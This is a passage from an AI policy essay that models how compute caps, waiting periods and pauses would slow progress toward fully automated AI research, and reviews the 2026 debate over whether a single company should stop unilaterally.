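where K is the developer's compute, which again doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on capabilities research. The term e^(ρF) represents AI's help with research, which grows tenfold from start to end. At full speed, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the developer spends half its compute on capabilities research.

If the journey takes T₀ months at full speed, cutting the share from 50% to x makes it take

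T = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(T₀/12) − 1) × √(0.5/x)] months.

With T₀ at 18, as in Gan's scenario, a 15% cap adds about 7 months. If the share starts at 64%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the cap adds about 9 months. Their own forecast is longer, at a year, perhaps partly because their cap could begin before AI fully automates engineering. Cutting the share from 50% to 15% adds less than 4 months if AI speeds up research so much that the journey takes only six months, and more than 9 months if the journey takes three years.

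So a cap buys less time when AI-driven research is fast, which is when people would need the time most. Waiting periods, by contrast, have little effect if AI contributes little to research and more if it contributes a lot. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, a waiting period would have no effect. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research therefore have little reason to oppose waiting periods.

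These differences are a good argument for using both a compute cap and a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap but would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has its main effect later.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether researchers or chips are the bottleneck. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's own work. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips. After accounting for this, he estimates that AI's direct share is below half.

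Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a cap cuts research compute from 64% to 15% of the total and labour stays the same, progress falls to 52% of its former speed. If AIs do all the work and their number falls in proportion to compute, progress falls to 23%. Larsen and Dean's cap counts the chips that run AI researchers as well as those used for experiments, so its effect should move towards the 23% figure as AI takes over more of the work.

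### Whether to slow down early or late

Like Christiano, the AI Futures Project thinks time is worth most close to dangerous ability, partly because researchers then have smarter AIs to help with safety. Yet a constant cap adds most of its time early. The same equation gives these durations, in months, if halfway means F = 0.5:

| Policy | Start to halfway | Halfway to end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
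| No restriction | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| 12-month stop at the start | 21.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| 15% for capabilities throughout | 21.9 | 3.5 | 25.4 |
| 10% throughout | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| 5% from halfway onwards | 15.1 | 7.9 | 23.0 |
| 12-month stop at halfway | 15.1 | 13.5 | 28.6 |

(The 10% row is close to the proposal for minimum shares, if safety work spills over as much as the group assumes.)

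The stop at the start and the late 5% limit each delay the end by about five months, but the early stop shortens the second half to two months, while the late limit lengthens it to nearly eight. A 15% cap throughout adds more than seven months, of which less than one falls in the second half. By the time the developer reaches halfway, its stock of chips has grown so much that a 15% cap no longer slows research much. A constant percentage therefore lets the developer use some of the hardware overhang during the slowdown.

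A late stop gives researchers a year to study the halfway model, but developers then go through the second half in about six weeks. The 5% limit gives researchers less time in total but spreads it over many levels of ability.

Gan points out that a developer that stops keeps its current model for longer, and that model may be dangerous. After the stop, the developer moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time exposed to each. In his scenario, if nobody learns anything during the stop, an early stop lowers total risk and one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. A late stop is therefore worthwhile only if people use the time well. The calculation assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, as people who worry about overhang believe, an early stop could also add risk.

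The table understates the practical case for starting early. At full speed, the second half takes less than three months. In that time, regulators would have to recognise the halfway point, agree on a limit and enforce it. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agreed AI had automated engineering, it might have passed more dangerous milestones. Smaller limits now would give auditors practice and set a precedent for stricter limits.

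Another reason is that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, as Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought. Time spent on security could leave the United States further ahead than racing would. The United States also has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down somewhat without falling behind.

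Negotiations also take time, which is partly why Lifland wants to start with a pause. But a country that uses up its lead early can't use it later. If the talks failed, it might have to race through the most dangerous stage.

In July, some members of the AI Futures Project thought aggressive pacing should begin at once, while others thought doing so would be neutral or only slightly good. They all favoured a moderate trial. Their median dates for the full automation of software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030, and the later that happens, the stronger the case for waiting to pace aggressively. But a moderate start doesn't require agreement on the date. A loose cap that tightened as models improved would give regulators practice now and save most of the slowdown for later.

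### One company stopping alone

A company can't choose most of these designs by itself, because its rivals would keep going. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against what he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if others continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's case against SURA. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that SURA makes one less likely. He also thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on careful companies reaching powerful AI first. If those companies stop and their worried employees quit, less careful people will build it.

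The fallback he wants to preserve is for careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, spend their lead making the AI safe, and release it just before a rival catches up. This is an extreme case of saving the slowdown until late. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing, whatever the motive. He compares it with the plans of people who openly want their side to dominate.

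The lead may also be too short to help. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, Alexander's fallback would provide almost no time for safety work when it mattered, and the race to gain that lead would have used up time that everyone else needed. Mowshowitz accepts that planning for a failed pause makes sense, but doubts that moderate pressure on companies to stop would damage such plans.

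In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his second choice, after a mutual pause, is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. That position is fairly close to Irving's. In response to Alexander's original essay, Irving proposed that a company stop, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows.

Irving would let the company choose whether to stop only frontier training or also stop smaller capabilities experiments. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry. It could adapt the definition later if other companies joined.

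This approach answers Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues. The company keeps its staff, earns money from its products and can return to the frontier. Unlike a compute cap, the approach also puts people on safety work immediately. By itself it might produce very little net delay, since a close rival could soon take over the frontier, and the company would have researchers and chips ready for a quick restart. Most of its value would come from persuading others to stop.

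The company should say beforehand how long it will wait and what would count as another company joining. Otherwise a rival could express support for pacing, move a few researchers and carry on training.
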